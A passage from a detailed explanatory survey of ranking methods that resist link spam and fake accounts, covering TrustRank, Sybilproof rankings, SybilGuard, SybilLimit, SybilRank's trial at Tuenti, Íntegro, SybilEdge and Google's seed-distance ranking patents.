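Adding seeds reduces the score that each link from a seed passes on. The group's total in the first example is α divided by the product of the number of seeds and the number of links on the seed, so with 20,005 seeds, as in the Swiss test, the same link would give the group about 26 times the average site's score. But the attacker would also have 112 times as many seeds to try. An attacker who obtains one of 50 links on each of 1 per cent of the seeds gets the same total however many seeds there are. A larger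 set is safer only if the attacker cannot deceive the same proportion of its members, which is doubtful if reviewers check each of them less carefully.

### Spammers who cooperate

A helper page wastes some of the trust that passes through it, since the spammer has no use for the helper's own score. Two spammers can avoid this waste by dropping their helpers and having their targets link only to each other. If each spammer brings in F from outside, each target then scores 5.67F instead of 3.06F. The total is still within the limit, which is now based on 2F, but all of it belongs to pages the spammers want to promote.

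*Link Spam Alliances* is mostly about such arrangements in ordinary PageRank, where the gain has the same cause. Two farms with 1,000 helpers each, and no links from outside, give their targets scores of about 460/N each. If the targets link to each other and stop linking back to their helpers, both scores rise to 851/N. If instead every helper links to both targets, each target gets the average of the two original scores, so the larger farm loses what the smaller one gains.

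Who benefits in a larger group depends on how the targets link to one another. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina consider ten farms with between 1,000 and 10,000 helpers each. If every target links to every other, all ten farms gain, and the smallest gains the most. If the targets form a ring, the farm with 10,000 helpers is worse off than it was alone, so its owner would do better to leave or to charge the others for staying. With four farms of 100 helpers each, 1,606 ways of linking the targets maximise their combined score, and one target's score can range from 32/N to 165/N depending on which is chosen.

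Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina believed that spammers already used all the techniques they analysed, but they report no counts of real alliances.

### Rankings that Sybils can always manipulate

The helper pages in a link farm are Sybils, and Douceur had already shown that a large system without a central authority cannot keep them out. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorts 90 later papers by approach and finds that about half still either recommend certifying identities, as Douceur did, or describe the problem without solving it.

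Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, assume that false nodes (Sybils) will get in and ask whether a ranking can make them useless to the attacker. They call a ranking Sybilproof if an attacker who owns one node can't do better by adding false nodes, however they are linked. Whether a ranking meets this definition can depend on whether "better" means a higher score or a higher place in the ranking.

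"Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms" (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric ranking is Sybilproof, apart from trivial ones that rank all nodes equally. A ranking is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so that renaming the nodes changes nothing. Ordinary PageRank is symmetric, but TrustRank is not, because it treats the seeds differently from other nodes with the same links.

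The proof uses the copied network from Ruderman's comparison of trust metrics. In the first PageRank example, C ranks first of the three pages with 0.397 and B ranks last with 0.215. The owner of B then copies all three pages and their links. The originals and the copies each get half the total score, so C and its copy, which have the same links, both score 0.199. B's owner now has a page tied for first place. If all restarts go to the original A, the copies score zero.

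Copying a whole network takes as many Sybils as there are honest nodes, which would be unrealistic on the web. But PageRank can be manipulated with far fewer Sybils than the proof uses, and Cheng and Friedman examined it in a 2006 follow-up, *Manipulability of PageRank under Sybil Strategies*. A page with no incoming links has a score of 0.15/N. If its owner adds one helper page and the two link only to each other, each scores 1/N, nearly seven times as much.

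A ranking must therefore favour some nodes over others to be Sybilproof, but that is not enough. In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman calls full personalisation, in which scores depend on who is asking, a necessary condition. Cheng and Friedman look for sufficient conditions among rankings that measure trust along paths from a chosen starting node, which can be a seed.

One such ranking scores each node by the maximum flow that can reach it from the seed through links of limited capacity. Any flow to a Sybil must first enter the attacker's group from honest nodes, so no Sybil can score higher than the attacker's single node did. The attacker may still move up the ranking by cutting links to other nodes to lower their scores.

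Scoring each node by its best single path closes that gap, so an attacker cannot use Sybils to raise its score or its rank. Suppose each link in a path multiplies the path's value by 0.85. If a node's best path runs through the attacker, the node already scores less than the attacker, so cutting it off does not improve the attacker's rank.

TrustRank fails even the weaker test. It adds up the trust from all paths, including those that pass through the same page repeatedly, so a helper can raise a target's trust from 0.85F to 3.06F. The gain can never exceed a factor of 3.6. Counting only the surfer's first visit to a page after each restart would remove this gain, because a page's own links affect only what the surfer does after arriving.

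### Beyond the theorems

A Sybilproof ranking keeps an attacker from using Sybils to raise their highest rank, but it may not limit how many high ranks they can take. Under the best-path rule, an attacker whose node scores 0.7 can link it to a million Sybils, each of which will score 0.595. None of them outranks the original node, so the ranking is still Sybilproof, but the Sybils may fill the search results just below it. The maximum-flow ranking has the same weakness if the Sybils' links have enough capacity. Levien found this problem in every rule that tests accounts separately.

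TrustRank has the opposite strength, which is that it limits what the whole group can gain. A target can gain somewhat from a helper, but the group shares at most 5.67F, so a million Sybils would have almost nothing each. Which protection is better depends on the use. A shopper choosing one seller needs to know that the top seller did not get there with Sybils, while a website that admits members, like Advogato, needs a limit on how many false members get in.

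Cheng and Friedman's theorems also assume that the honest links are fixed and that the attacker starts with one node. But honeypots and comment spam add honest links, and spammers who each control a well-placed node can cooperate. A ranking can be Sybilproof and still put spam first if enough honest people link to the spam. Similarly, the bound on S limits what an attacker can gain from a given F but does not limit F itself.

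Later work balances resistance to false nodes against other goals. In *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense*, Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues (2018) model ranking as a game between rankers and spammers, and weigh a ranking's resistance to spam against how much it distorts the scores. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse aim for a reputation system that tolerates Sybils without excluding them. They present their account of the trade-offs as a conjecture, so the theory was still incomplete long after 2005.

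### Finding the farms

A search engine can also look for the link patterns that benefit attackers most. *Link Spam Alliances* describes the amplification factor, the ratio of a group's total score to the score it receives from outside. A group that keeps all its trust has a factor of up to 1/(1 − α), or 6.67, the same as in the bound above. Spammers can hide by linking to honest pages, but their group then loses trust. If half the trust leaves at each step, the group's total falls from 5.67F to 1.48F. The measure also picks out honest groups, such as bloggers who often link to one another, so a high factor is only a reason to look more closely.

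Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina developed another measure, spam mass, with Pavel Berkhin and Jan Pedersen, and the full paper on it appeared in 2006. It estimates how much of a page's PageRank comes from spam. A program computes PageRank twice, first with jumps to all pages and then with jumps only to pages known to be good. If the two scores are p and p̃, the relative spam mass is

(p − p̃)/p

A value near 1 means almost none of the page's score comes from known good pages. The measure is nearly the same comparison as the ratio of TrustRank to PageRank that Castillo and colleagues used on British hosts.

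Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that, in tests on AltaVista's index of August 2003, about 95 per cent of the 25,000 sites the method flagged were targets of very large link farms. Those 25,000 sites were less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the index, and the 95 per cent figure does not measure what share of all link farms the method found. A search engine that acted on the list without checking it would have wrongly accused about 1,250 sites.

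An honest site can be mistaken for spam when no known good page leads to it. It gets no score in the second computation, so its spam mass is 1, the same as a farm with no outside links. The remedy is a large and varied set of known good pages, which requires reviewing more pages or borrowing more from directories.

Spam mass also fails to detect the attack that works best against seeds. Suppose one target has 1,000 helpers and receives F = 10/N through links from good pages. Its PageRank is about 491/N, of which 460/N comes from random jumps to the farm, so its spam mass is 0.94. A second target has ten helpers but receives F = 1,000/N. Its PageRank is about 3,068/N and its spam mass is 0.002. The second target's PageRank is about six times as high, yet it appears almost entirely legitimate. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina acknowledge that the method fails on targets that get most of their score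 through links from outside the farm.

A search engine that used both TrustRank and spam mass would give attackers a strong reason to concentrate on getting links from honest sites, because neither method can distinguish a link given freely from one obtained by a trick.

### Penalties for bad recommendations

EigenTrust described this attack in file-sharing networks, where spies sent good files and then recommended accomplices who sent bad ones. The good ratings that honest peers gave the spies were the attack links.

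In the 2007 workshop paper *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Donato, Paniccia and colleagues presented several defences, most of them borrowed from work on web spam. They tested the defences on a simulated network with 100 honest peers and 5 pre-trusted ones, and varied the proportion of malicious peers. Honest peers sent bad files by mistake 2 per cent of the time.

Donato and colleagues' simplest defence ran EigenTrust with the ratings reversed, again starting from the pre-trusted peers. In the original spy attack, the spies rate only their accomplices, who rate no honest peers. The reversed ratings therefore contain no path from the pre-trusted peers to the attackers, and the program can assign a score of zero to any peer it does not reach. Attackers can escape this defence by giving some good ratings to honest peers. Donato and colleagues tested this too, and found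 that the defence then needed a cut-off, which also wiped out the scores of some honest peers.

Two new measures, which use the negative ratings EigenTrust discards, worked better. A peer's badness is the sum of the negative ratings others give it, with more weight for ratings from trusted peers. This exposes peers that send bad files but not the spies, whose files are always good. A peer's dishonesty is the total badness of the peers it has rated. Spies rate accomplices whose badness is high, so their dishonesty is also high. The program can then penalise a peer for its recommendations even if all its files are good.

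The table gives the percentage of downloads that were bad, first with EigenTrust alone and then with the two measures added.

| Malicious peers | Original spy attack | Accomplices also rate honest peers well | Spies, with accomplices who rate honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 → 3 | 6 → 3 | 5 → 4 |
| 10% | 23 → 3 | 6 → 3 | 9 → 5 |
| 25% | 39 → 3 | 15 → 3 | 22 → 6 |
| 50% | 56 → 2 | 36 → 2 | 30 → 8 |
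| 70% | 60 → 2 | 50 → 2 | 42 → 12 |

In the first two attacks, the new measures reduce bad downloads to about the level caused by honest peers' mistakes. EigenTrust alone does better in the second attack than in the first, because the accomplices give away some of their trust when they rate honest peers. If the peers that send bad files stop lying about others (last column), dishonesty no longer helps to identify them, and up to 12 per cent of downloads are still bad.

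This protection also penalises some honest peers. They send an occasional bad file and rate others who do the same, so their badness and dishonesty are also above zero. When Donato and colleagues set the cut-off at the network's average, the program penalised many honest peers if there were few malicious ones. Carefully chosen cut-offs kept such errors below 3 per cent, but Donato and colleagues knew which simulated peers were honest. Operators of a real network would not know this when choosing a cut-off. The researchers left cut-offs that adapt to the attack for later work.

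They also left out attackers who work together to discredit honest peers. Bad ratings have little effect on EigenTrust alone, but badness counts them and gives more weight to those from trusted peers. Spies earn trust by sending good files, so a spy's bad ratings of an honest peer would carry more weight. The damage would also spread, because every peer that had rated the victim would then look more dishonest.

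## Fake accounts in social networks: the method tested on real attackers (2006–2015 and after)

A trust ranking can't control how many attack links an attacker gets, and on the web an attacker could get thousands by using a program that posts comments. Social networks looked safer because a link there is a friendship, which both people have to agree to.

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) bases its defence on this difference. It is much easier for one person to open a million accounts than to make a million friends. The fake accounts can all befriend one another, but only the attack links connect them to honest users. These links form a bottleneck between a large group of accounts and the rest of the network. Yu and colleagues argue that honest social networks tend not to have such bottlenecks.

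Finding the worst bottleneck is NP-hard, so SybilGuard uses random walks instead. A short walk from an honest user will probably stay among honest users, because few of the links it could take lead to fakes. In a network with n honest users and g attack links, a walk of w steps from a randomly chosen honest user has at most a gw/n chance of crossing an attack link. With a million honest users, 100 attack links and 2,000 steps, the limit is 20 per cent. This limit is an average over all honest users, and the risk is higher for someone who has befriended a fake.

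### From 2,000 fakes per link to ten

SybilGuard has no central operator. Each user decides which other accounts to accept and so acts as their own seed. User V accepts account S if a walk from V and a walk from S pass through the same node.

Two honest users' walks should meet, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. If each walk visits about √n users at random out of n, the two sets will probably overlap. The walks need about √n log n steps for this, or roughly 2,000 in a network of a million. The calculation assumes that the network is fast-mixing, which means that a walk's position soon hardly depends on where it started. The number of steps this takes, called the mixing time, grows only with log n in such a network.

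To limit the fakes, every user fixes in advance which outgoing link a walk takes after arriving by each incoming link. Two walks that cross the same link in the same direction therefore follow the same route from there on, so all the walks that leave the fake region over one attack link merge into a single route. The users along that route keep a register with w entries, one for each possible number of steps since a walk began, so at most w fakes can register through each attack link.

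That is about 2,000 fakes per link in a network of a million, so 500 attack links would let in as many fakes as there are honest users. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) reduced the number of fakes per link to about ten. Each user runs thousands of walks of about ten steps instead of a few long ones, and compares only the last link of each walk. Short walks seldom reach an attack link, and they leave fewer register entries for the fakes to occupy. A few of a user's walks will still reach the fakes, so SybilLimit also caps how many accounts any one walk can admit.

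| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes accepted per attack link | On the order of √n log n | On the order of log n |
| The same, with a million honest users | About 2,000 | About 10 |
| Attack links beyond which the guarantee fails | About 15,000 | About 100,000 |
| Attack links needed for fakes to equal honest users | About 500 | About 100,000 |

Both guarantees assume a fast-mixing honest region, and they hold with high probability for most honest users, not for all of them.

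Yu and colleagues also prove that no scheme based only on mixing time can do much better. An attacker can attach a handful of fakes to each deceived user, and the network will still mix about as fast as an honest one of the same size, so any such scheme must accept those fakes. The method can therefore catch an attacker with a million fakes and 100 real friends, but not one whose fakes each have their own real friend.

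To test whether real networks mix fast enough, Yu and colleagues ran SybilLimit on data from Friendster and LiveJournal, with more than 900,000 people each, and on a network of 106,002 computer scientists linked by joint papers. Walks of 10 steps were enough in the first two and 15 in the third, and SybilLimit accepted 10 to 20 fake accounts per attack link. They called these results the first evidence that real social networks are fast-mixing. But they had first removed people with fewer than five links, who are probably among the hardest for a walk to reach.

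### SybilRank

By 2011 the approach had attracted more attention from researchers than many of its alternatives, according to *Distributed Computing Column 43*. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, found little evidence that companies had adopted it. They designed SybilRank for a company that can see its whole network and employs people to inspect suspicious accounts. SybilRank ranks all accounts, and the staff inspect them starting from the bottom.

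SybilRank begins by dividing a fixed amount of trust equally among the seeds. At each step, every account gives away all its trust in equal shares to its friends and receives shares from them:

T⁽ⁱ⁾(v) = Σ T⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾(u)/deg(u)

Here T⁽ⁱ⁾(v) is the trust of account v after i steps, deg(u) is the number of friends u has, and the sum covers all of v's friends. No trust decays or returns to the seeds.

If the program ran long enough, each account's trust would depend only on its number of friends, whether the account was real or fake. SybilRank therefore stops after about log n steps, when trust should have spread fairly evenly among the real users but little of it will have crossed the attack links. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, because accounts with more friends collect more trust.

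Cao and colleagues illustrate this with five real users, four fakes and one attack link. Two of the real users are seeds and each start with 324 units of trust.

| Account | Friends | Trust after 4 steps | Trust per friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 3 | 131 | 43.7 |
| Seed | 2 | 93 | 46.5 |
| Real user | 3 | 144 | 48.0 |
| Real user | 2 | 92 | 46.0 |
| Real user who befriended a fake | 3 | 90 | 30.0 |
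| Fake with a real friend | 3 | 54 | 18.0 |
| Two other fakes, each | 3 | 16 | 5.3 |
| Last fake | 2 | 12 | 6.0 |

Every real user scores higher than every fake. After more than 50 steps, all nine accounts would have 27 units per friend, so the ranking would be useless.

The formula also implies that an account's score is the average of its friends' scores one step earlier. After three steps, the friends of the fake with the attack link scored 42, 6 and 6, so the fake scores 18 after four. A fake scores low because most of its friends are fakes. If all its friends were real, it would score about as well as a real user.

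Cao and colleagues designed SybilRank without the restarts that EigenTrust and TrustRank use, because restarts give high trust to any fake close to a seed and leave most real users with very little. In a simulation with 10,000 real users, EigenTrust gave more than 9,400 of them scores indistinguishable from those of the fakes. SybilRank gave all the real users roughly equal scores, with a clear gap between them and the fakes. Adding friendships among the fakes helped them against EigenTrust but made them easier for SybilRank to find.

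SybilRank's guarantee is similar to SybilLimit's. The number of fakes that outrank real users is on the order of log n per attack link, if the honest region mixes fast and the attacker's links fall at random. A clever attacker would instead place the links near a seed. When Cao and colleagues simulated this with 200 attack links on a sample of Facebook, all six schemes they compared did worse, though SybilRank's results were the most stable.

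### The trial at Tuenti

Tuenti was the largest social network in Spain, with about 11 million users. Its 14 inspectors deleted between 800 and 1,500 fake accounts a day. They relied mainly on users' reports of abuse, about 12,000 a day, but only about 5 per cent of the reported accounts were fake.

Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on the whole network as of August 2011, with 1.4 billion friendships. They first cut the links of accounts with extremely many friends and set aside very new users, who had not had time to make friends. To choose seeds, they divided the network into communities with a standard program and inspected about 100 accounts spread among these communities. Those that passed became the seeds, at most about one in 110,000 accounts.

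The staff then inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts, and every one was fake. They also inspected 100 random accounts from each group of 50,000 in the ranking. All 100 from the lowest group were fake, as were about 90 per cent of the 400 from the lowest four groups, which together held 200,000 accounts. With a sample of 400, the 90 per cent estimate has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

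At 350 an hour, one inspector could check the 200,000 accounts in about 570 hours and find some 180,000 fakes. Finding as many through user reports would take about 10,300 hours, so SybilRank made inspectors 18 times as productive.

That ratio probably overstates the lasting benefit, because SybilRank was searching for all the fakes that had built up by August 2011, and later runs would have had fewer to find. User reports can also flag real people who are abusive. SybilRank's advantage is still large, and the trial used fakes that real attackers had made for their own purposes, whereas the attacks on EigenTrust were simulated.

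Above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the share of fakes dropped abruptly to about 50 per cent and then to about 10. Cao and colleagues attribute the drop to fakes that had befriended many real users, which SybilRank ranks high. They also estimated how many fakes the whole network contained, but Tuenti kept the figure confidential. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the 180,000 were most of Tuenti's fakes or a small part of them.

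### Honest strangers

In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (2010), Viswanath, Post and colleagues had already questioned what such schemes detect. They compared four schemes, including SybilGuard and SybilLimit, by turning each one's decisions into a ranking. They ran all four on an artificial network of two 256-person communities with few links between them, starting from a trusted person in one community.

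The four rankings all put the trusted person's community first and the other community second, but they ordered people differently within each community. Viswanath and colleagues concluded that the schemes work by detecting the community around the seed. An ordinary community-detection algorithm, not designed for security, found fakes about as well as they did.

If so, the schemes will confuse fakes with honest people from other communities. To test this, Viswanath and colleagues started with an artificial network of 512 honest people with about 3,900 links. They moved the links a few at a time until only five still joined its two halves. At each stage they attached 256 fakes through 40 random links and measured how often a random honest person outranked a random fake. By the end, all four schemes did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time.

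The final result is not surprising, because the fakes were better connected to the seed than half of the honest people were. About 20 of the 40 attack links would have led to the seed's half of the network, while the honest people in the other half had only five links to it.

Viswanath and colleagues then repeated the test on eight real networks with between 514 and 14,845 members, one of them Advogato's. The more clearly a network divided into communities, the worse the schemes did, with a correlation of −0.81. The correlation is strong, but it comes from only eight fairly small networks, and the simulation favored the attackers, with one fake for every four honest people and one attack link for every 20 honest links. On Advogato's network that gives about 2,150 attack links for 1,316 fakes. SybilLimit's guarantee only limits it to about ten fakes per attack link, so with this many links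 it could accept all 1,316 without breaking the guarantee.

Networks with separate communities also tend to mix slowly, because a walk takes a long time to get from one community to another. Cao and colleagues cite two studies, one of them by Dell'Amico and Roudier (2009), that found longer mixing times than expected in some social networks. Cao and colleagues also measured mixing within each of Tuenti's 25 largest communities. For walks from random users, the average number of steps needed was mostly below 100, a much looser limit than the 10 or 15 steps Yu and colleagues had used for whole networks.

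When a network mixes slowly, both long and short walks cause problems. By the gw/n formula, making walks ten times as long multiplies their maximum chance of crossing into the fake region by ten. Short walks pass less trust to fake accounts, but honest users far from any seed also receive too little and look fake themselves.

At Tuenti, Cao and colleagues found that walks from confirmed fakes needed far more steps than walks from random users, and they saw this as support for SybilRank. But SybilRank had caught the fakes in this test, and it catches fakes with poor connections to real users, so walks from them were bound to take many steps. The test does not show how well connected the remaining fakes were.

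### Fakes with real friends

The most damaging evidence concerns how easily attackers can form attack links. Yu and colleagues designed SybilGuard for friends, such as colleagues or relatives, who trusted each other not to launch an attack and had exchanged a secret key outside the system, for example by phone. On Facebook, a stranger can become a friend as soon as someone accepts a request. *Social Turing Tests* (2012) cites early studies that found Facebook users were often careless about whose requests they accepted.

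Yazan Boshmaf and colleagues tested Facebook's defences in *The Socialbot Network* (2011) by releasing automated accounts that tried to befriend real users. According to Cao and colleagues, Facebook's automatic system detected only 20 per cent of these accounts, and users had flagged almost all of those. *Íntegro* (2015), a paper on a system that Boshmaf helped to build, states that attackers can befriend large numbers of real users with simple social tricks, which invalidates the assumption behind graph-based detection.

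Cao and colleagues also cite conflicting evidence from a study which found that fakes connected mostly with other fakes. The researchers designed SybilRank against attackers who make accounts in bulk and have too few resources to win many real friends for each one.

Fakes on Renren, a large Chinese social network, behaved differently. According to Cao and colleagues, 70 per cent of the fakes that Yang, Wilson and colleagues detected there had no links to any other fake. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011) describes how Yang's team worked with the company to detect fakes from their features instead of their place in the network. A later version of the study, with the same title, reports more than 100,000 detections and uses a dataset of 650,000 fakes.

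Cao and colleagues answer that SybilRank depends on how few links run between fakes and real users, and is not very sensitive to how the fakes connect to one another. But if a fake's only friends are real users, every one of its links is an attack link. Its score is then the average of real users' scores, which gives no basis for ranking it near the bottom.

Cao and colleagues also note that Tuenti was invitation-only, so every fake there began with a link to its inviter. They found that Tuenti's fakes did link densely to one another. But the inviter could have been a real user, and Cao and colleagues looked for dense links among the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts, where SybilRank would be expected to put clustered fakes. Renren's figure is better evidence of how fakes in general behave, because it did not come from a method for finding clusters. It is less certain whether that figure applies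 to an invitation-only network.

An attacker can also obtain friendships by using stolen accounts, which come with their owners' friends. According to a report that Cao and colleagues cite, 1.5 million fake or stolen Facebook accounts were on sale in February 2010. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that, because of these existing friendships, SybilGuard protected less well against stolen accounts than against malicious users, and they suggested limiting each user to about 30 links.

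### Better seeds and weaker links

A fairly simple remedy for the problem of separate communities is to put seeds in all of them, much as the web researchers tried to cover every subject with seeds. Cao and colleagues tested this on an artificial network of five communities, each with 2,000 people, with only 500 links joining the central community to the other four. SybilRank, EigenTrust and a community-detection algorithm all did better with ten seeds in each community than with 50 in the central one. SybilRank was the most accurate with either arrangement.

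Attackers can form a community too, so a program cannot safely choose the seeds by itself. At Tuenti, a person inspected every candidate seed. The ten largest communities each had hundreds of fakes among the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts, so SybilRank also found fakes inside communities of mostly real people.

Placing seeds well does nothing about fakes with many real friends. To address these, *Íntegro* uses records of people's activity to predict which real users are likely to befriend fakes. It then gives those users' links much lower weights and ranks all accounts by a random walk from a known real account, much as SybilRank does. Attackers have far less control over how real users have behaved than over how their fake accounts look and behave.

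The nine accounts in the SybilRank example show why this can work. Suppose the program cuts the weight of each of the deceived user's three links to a quarter, and divides each account's trust by the total weight of its links instead of their number. After four steps, the score of the fake they befriended falls from 18 to 9, because less trust reaches the deceived user and so less can pass on to the fakes. The deceived user's own score rises from 30 to 42, because their trust is divided by a smaller total weight.

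The fake's score falls because its links to other fakes keep their full weight and now count for more in its average. With this way of dividing the trust, a fake whose only friends were deceived users would still get the average of their scores, because its links would all have the same low weight. Weighting the links helps against fakes that have both real and fake friends, but not against the isolated fakes that were common on Renren.

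*Íntegro* requires only that its predictions of who will be deceived are better than random. Its designers also tested it against SybilRank at Tuenti, which by then had more than 15 million active users. Boshmaf (2016) reports that Íntegro's precision (the share of accounts flagged as fake that really were fake) was, in the best case, ten times as high as SybilRank's. SybilRank's precision had been about 90 per cent among the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts in 2011, and a figure that high cannot rise tenfold, so the improvement must come from a part of the ranking, or a state of the network, in which SybilRank did far worse.

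Other researchers accepted that the schemes detect communities and built on that. *SoK*, a 2013 review by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, traces the connection between these defences and the mathematics of random walks, and uses it to develop a community-detection algorithm. It treats community detection as a useful tool for defence, whereas Viswanath and colleagues had stressed its limits.

*Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, a later paper by Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues, divides existing schemes into those that detect fakes and those that tolerate them. A scheme that tolerates fakes limits what they can do without identifying them. SumUp, for example, limits how many votes fakes can cast, and Ostra limits how much unwanted communication an attacker can send. How hard it is to get an attack link still matters, because each new link may allow more votes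 or messages. In the 2010 tests, SumUp's accuracy varied widely between networks because it counts every vote from an area around the trusted user, and fakes sometimes got into that area.

### Friend requests as evidence

SybilRank and *Íntegro* can rank an account only after it has made friends. By then a fake may already have bothered many people, and the ranking at Tuenti excluded very new users. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a method for Facebook that examines the friend requests a new account sends. It considers whom the account approaches and how those people respond, since people respond differently to fakes than to real users.

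In tests on Facebook's network, SybilEdge ranked a random real user above a random fake more than nine times in ten, a score above 0.9 on the measure that Viswanath and colleagues used. *Friend or Faux* presents this as the first time a graph-based method had done so well on new users who had sent only a few requests. SybilEdge also kept working when some of its training accounts were mislabelled and when fakes chose their targets in different ways.

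SybilEdge uses people's refusals of friend requests, which a map of existing friendships does not record. If a fake account sends 50 requests and five real users accept, SybilRank would use only those five links. SybilEdge also uses the decisions of the 45 people who did not accept, and no reviewer has to ask them about the account.

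## Search engines since 2006: distance from known good sites, and rented reputation

Website owners can't refuse links the way people can refuse friend requests, so search engines have no refusals to use as a signal. They can still set how much a single link counts. In October 2006, Google applied for a patent on a ranking method in which one link from one seed is meant to have little effect. The US patent office granted the patent in 2015 and a continuation in 2018.

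Google's *Producing a ranking for pages using distances in a web-link graph* (2015) describes a method that, like TrustRank, starts from a set of high-quality seed pages. The method gives every link a length and measures each page's distance from the seeds as the total length of the links along the shortest path. Pages closer to the seeds rank higher.

### Distance instead of shared trust

*PageRank Updated*, a blog post about the 2018 continuation, quotes the patent's requirements that seeds be reliable, cover a wide range of subjects and have many useful outgoing links. The two example seeds are the Google Directory and the New York Times.

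According to the patent, using distance makes it practical to have more seeds. The patent describes a version of PageRank that starts from trusted pages, and says the whole system would have to be solved again for each seed. That is true only if every seed needs a separate score. TrustRank needs only one run for any number of seeds, but Google's method can't combine them in a single run because it treats them separately.

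A link's length can depend on how many links are on the page it comes from. Suppose, for illustration, that each link on a page with m links has length ln(m/0.85), where ln is the natural logarithm. A link then has length 2.5 on a page with ten links and 4.1 on a page with 50. TrustRank passes 0.85/m of the page's trust along each of the same links. Adding the lengths is equivalent to multiplying these shares, so the shortest path from a seed is the single path that would carry the most trust.

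Unlike a TrustRank score, a page's distance from the known good sites depends only on the shortest path, so a spammer who posts links on many message boards gains no more than the best single link would give. Helper pages don't help either, because a loop only makes a path longer.

The logarithmic lengths also limit how much an attacker gains by linking to many pages from one. If every link had the same length, an attacker with one page close to the seeds could place a million false pages only one link further away. With logarithmic lengths, a page with a million links puts each linked page 14 units further from the seeds.

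### The second closest seed

If a page's rank depended only on its distance from the closest seed, a spammer could raise it with a link from a single seed. Google's patent therefore covers ranking pages by their distance from the kth closest seed, where k is greater than one and less than the number of seeds.

In this example, P, Q and R are seeds, and H, M and X are other pages. H is an honest page that both P and Q link to. M is an honest page on a specialised subject, and only R links to it. X is a spam page whose owner has posted a link to it on P's message board. The lengths of these links are 3 from P to H, 4 from Q to H, 2 from R to M and 1 from P to X. Q also links to P, with a length of 5.

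| Page | Distance from P | Distance from Q | Distance from R | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H (honest) | 3 | 4 | No path | 3 | 4 |
| M (honest) | No path | No path | 2 | 2 | No path |
| X (spam) | 1 | 6 | No path | 1 | 6 |

Lower scores rank higher. With k = 1, the spam page ranks first and H last. With k = 2, H ranks first, because X's second closest seed is 6 away. To get back to the top, the spammer would also need a short link from Q. But M drops from second place to last, below the spam page, because its subject has only one seed. A higher k makes it more important to have several seeds in every subject.

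The path from Q to the spam page X runs through P. If an attacker's page has one link from a captured seed, its distance from its second-nearest seed is the length of that link plus the distance to the captured seed from the nearest other seed. The protection therefore depends on the seeds being far apart. If the link from Q to P had a length of 1 instead of 5, X would be 2 away from its second seed and would rank first again, even though the attacker had captured only one seed.

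This is awkward because the patent asks for well-connected seeds, which are likely to link to one another. For instance, a web directory would normally list a major newspaper. A program could ignore paths that run through another seed, but that would also cut some honest pages off from their second seed.

More seeds can make the attack easier if k stays the same. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of getting a link from any given seed, independently of the others. The chance of getting links from at least three seeds is about 0.1 per cent with 20 seeds and 99.7 per cent with 1,000. Honest pages also move closer to the seeds as the set grows, which offsets part of the attacker's advantage, but a value of k that is safe for a small set may not be safe for a large one.

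Raising k above 1 can also let an attacker improve its rank by cutting off other pages, which was impossible under the best-path rule that Cheng and Friedman studied. Suppose an attacker's page is at distance 1 from its closest seed and 10 from its second closest. An honest page is at distance 2 from a different seed, and also 2 from the attacker's closest seed through the attacker's page. With k = 2, the honest page scores 2 and the attacker's page scores 10, so the honest page ranks higher. If the attacker deletes its link to the honest page, and the honest page has no other path from a second seed, the honest page falls below the attacker's.

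### Computing distances for trillions of links

A related Google patent, *Distributed parallel determination of single and multiple source shortest paths* (Alpert and Hajaj, 2014), describes a system that divides the calculation among many servers so that it can handle hundreds of billions of nodes and trillions of links. Hajaj is also the inventor named on the distance patent.

Each server keeps a table of the few closest seeds found so far for each of its nodes, with their distances. When it finds a shorter distance to a node, it records it, adds the length of each outgoing link, and sends each total to the server responsible for the linked node. That server ignores the total unless it improves on the distances already in its table. The calculation ends when no server has an improvement left to send. To avoid wasted work, servers send short distances first, since longer ones are more likely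 to need replacing.

Each node's entry holds only a small fixed number of seeds, such as three, so adding seeds doesn't make the table grow. Alpert and Hajaj mention hundreds or even thousands of seeds, which people can choose partly or entirely by hand. They write that a ranking would generally use a seed other than the closest, and that some versions use the third closest.

### Evidence that Google uses it

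A patent does not prove that its owner uses the method. According to Search Engine Journal's *Link Distance Ranking Algorithms*, Google says it doesn't use everything it patents and sometimes uses an idea differently from how the patent describes it.

Jonathan Tang, a former Google engineer, wrote in a comment quoted in *PageRank Updated* that Google stopped using the original PageRank in 2006. The replacement gave roughly similar results but was much faster because the program no longer had to repeat the calculation until the scores settled. The date and description fit the distance patent, though Tang did not mention the patent or seeds in the quoted passages.

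In May 2024, internal documentation for a Google programming interface became public. One entry in its list of data fields describes a PageRank score calculated by a "NearestSeeds" method and includes an instruction for Google's teams to use that score as the production value. The wording is close to that of the patents. Google warned against drawing conclusions about its search engine from material that might be outdated, incomplete or out of context. The entry also doesn't show which seeds Google uses, the value of k or how much the score matters.

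The US government's antitrust case against Google produced better evidence. The US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) contains notes of a conversation between Hyung-Jin Kim and James Allan, the computer scientist who was Google's expert witness. The notes describe PageRank as "a single signal relating to distance from a known good source" and as an input to Google's quality score, an estimate of how trustworthy a page is.

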